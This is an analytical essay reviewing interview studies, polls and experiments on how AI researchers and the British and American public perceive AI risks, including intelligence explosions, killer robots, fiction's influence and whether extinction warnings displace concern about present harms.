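For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

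The reasons they gave have little in common with *The Terminator*, because none requires a machine to hate people. In 18 interviews, participants worried that self-improving AI would make every other danger from AI worse. One, from a non-profit organisation, said of automated research, "It just speeds up other threat models." In 17 interviews, participants worried that regulators and everyone else would be unable to keep up. Participants in six interviews mentioned the concentration of power in whichever company or country developed such AI first, and in six they mentioned the loss of people's jobs or relevance.

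Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One doctoral student said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers said their managers encouraged such conversations. People inside the companies may see progress earlier, but the companies also attract believers and have investors to impress. The interviews don't show which of these explains the difference.

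The interviews are much better evidence of worried researchers' reasoning than of how many researchers are worried. The high proportion, 20 out of 25, is not an estimate for the whole profession. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" and others through recommendations and professional contacts. In addition, one author alone developed the categories for the answers.

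### What the public means by AI

People who say that AI is frightening may be thinking of a chatbot, a factory arm or Skynet. For *Scary Robots*, a study from before ChatGPT, Cave, Coughlan and Kanta Dihal asked a nationally representative sample of British people what AI was. Only 42 per cent gave a plausible definition, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. The participants also responded to four hopeful and four fearful stories about AI. They were most familiar with the stories about automation, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans.

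In a 2016 British Science Association poll, 60 per cent of the public expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years, according to Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016). Thirty-six per cent believed that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity. But those respondents could have meant a 2 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance, and they could have been thinking of a hostile machine, a paperclip factory or a war that people fight with AI weapons.

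Later British polls often measure broader attitudes to AI. In a poll by the Tony Blair Institute and Ipsos, 39 per cent of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity. *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* (Say, 2025) reports that 72 per cent of 3,513 British residents surveyed said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2022. A person could give that answer out of concern about decisions on welfare benefits, faked videos or the end of the world. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research on public attitudes for typically treating AI as a single thing.

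In the American forecasting panel, the public thought an AI disaster less likely than experts did, which goes against the idea that films have terrified the public. Asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, members of the public gave a median probability of 35 per cent. The experts gave 62 per cent and the superforecasters 70. These forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

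The public also expects slower progress. The panel estimated when AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The public's median estimate was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The public group is mostly made up of especially engaged volunteers from earlier studies, reweighted to match the American population, so people who avoid such surveys may think differently.

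None of these polls measures the same people's views on whether progress will be fast, whether humans will lose control and whether the machines will be hostile, so they can't show how many people confuse the three. The questionnaire in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer. It separates loss of control from responsibility for everyday harms, and has participants consider the AI system's behaviour, not its developers' intentions. But one of its statements combines two claims, that future AI may develop in harmful ways and that humans may be unable to control the harm. A direct test would describe several futures to different people, varying the speed of progress and the machines' motives independently, and have them rate how likely and how frightening each one was.

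### Killer robots on screen and in print

LeCun blamed films such as *The Terminator* for fears of extinction. The political scientists Young and Carpenter used a survey experiment on autonomous weapons to test a related claim, that science fiction influences real political arguments. Writing for Good Authority, they explain that campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots" to attract attention to a complicated issue, and that the media have adopted the phrase. They found that watching science fiction predicts people's attitudes to robotics. But people who already distrust machines may choose films in which machines are defeated, so this link does not show that the films changed anyone's mind.

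The name "killer robots" seems to affect public opinion less than its critics suppose. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans described by openDemocracy, 55 per cent opposed weapons that choose their own human targets. Carpenter also tested two descriptions of the campaign for a ban, one as the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and the other as a campaign against fully autonomous weapons. Support was the same for both, and Carpenter concludes that the weapons themselves scare people.

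That is good evidence that campaigners do not create the fear with a slogan. It is weaker evidence about films, because people who read the neutral description may have pictured the Terminator anyway. The weapons are also a different danger from a robot uprising, since an army would send them out on purpose.

Stories can also make people's worries more varied. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), researchers sorted the harms that participants named into 17 types. In the group without stories, three types made up nearly 80 per cent of the answers: damage to health, loss of services and loss of privacy. The researchers measured variety with Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more types. It was 2.33 without stories, equivalent to an even spread over five types; 2.93 with stories, equivalent to between seven and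 eight; and 3.70 when participants also discussed the stories, equivalent to thirteen. Political harms and violence came up only in the discussion group.

The result is evidence against the idea that fiction can only mislead people about technology. However, more variety does not necessarily mean more accuracy, and a story about a hospital, written to help people think, is very different from a film about a war with machines.

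### Whether warnings crowd out present harms

Bareis and colleagues worried that talk of extinction distracts from problems AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens in individual people. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the participants who encountered messages about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms.

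People can worry about two problems at once more easily than governments can act on both, because parliaments have limited time and research councils have limited money. The experiment therefore doesn't answer most of Bareis and colleagues' criticism. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible.

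### Fear among people who like technology

Technophobia means fear that goes beyond the evidence, and by that definition, few of the worried experts in these studies are technophobic. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Experts on the forecasting panel put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent if progress is rapid, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports forecasts of a ten-year jump in life expectancy. Chan and colleagues, who modelled the intelligence explosion, have not rejected the technology either, whatever their motives. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,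 and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

The third wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* found that a growing share of the public expected AI to harm society, even though a third used chatbots at least once a month and more people said they understood AI. This is some evidence against unfamiliarity being the main cause of fear, but the people who became more pessimistic may not have been the ones using chatbots, and respondents rated their own understanding.

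In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 55 per cent said that concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may well be right about people who think AI means robots. But more than half of those surveyed put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent or more, so many of them must think that a person can understand AI research and still be worried.
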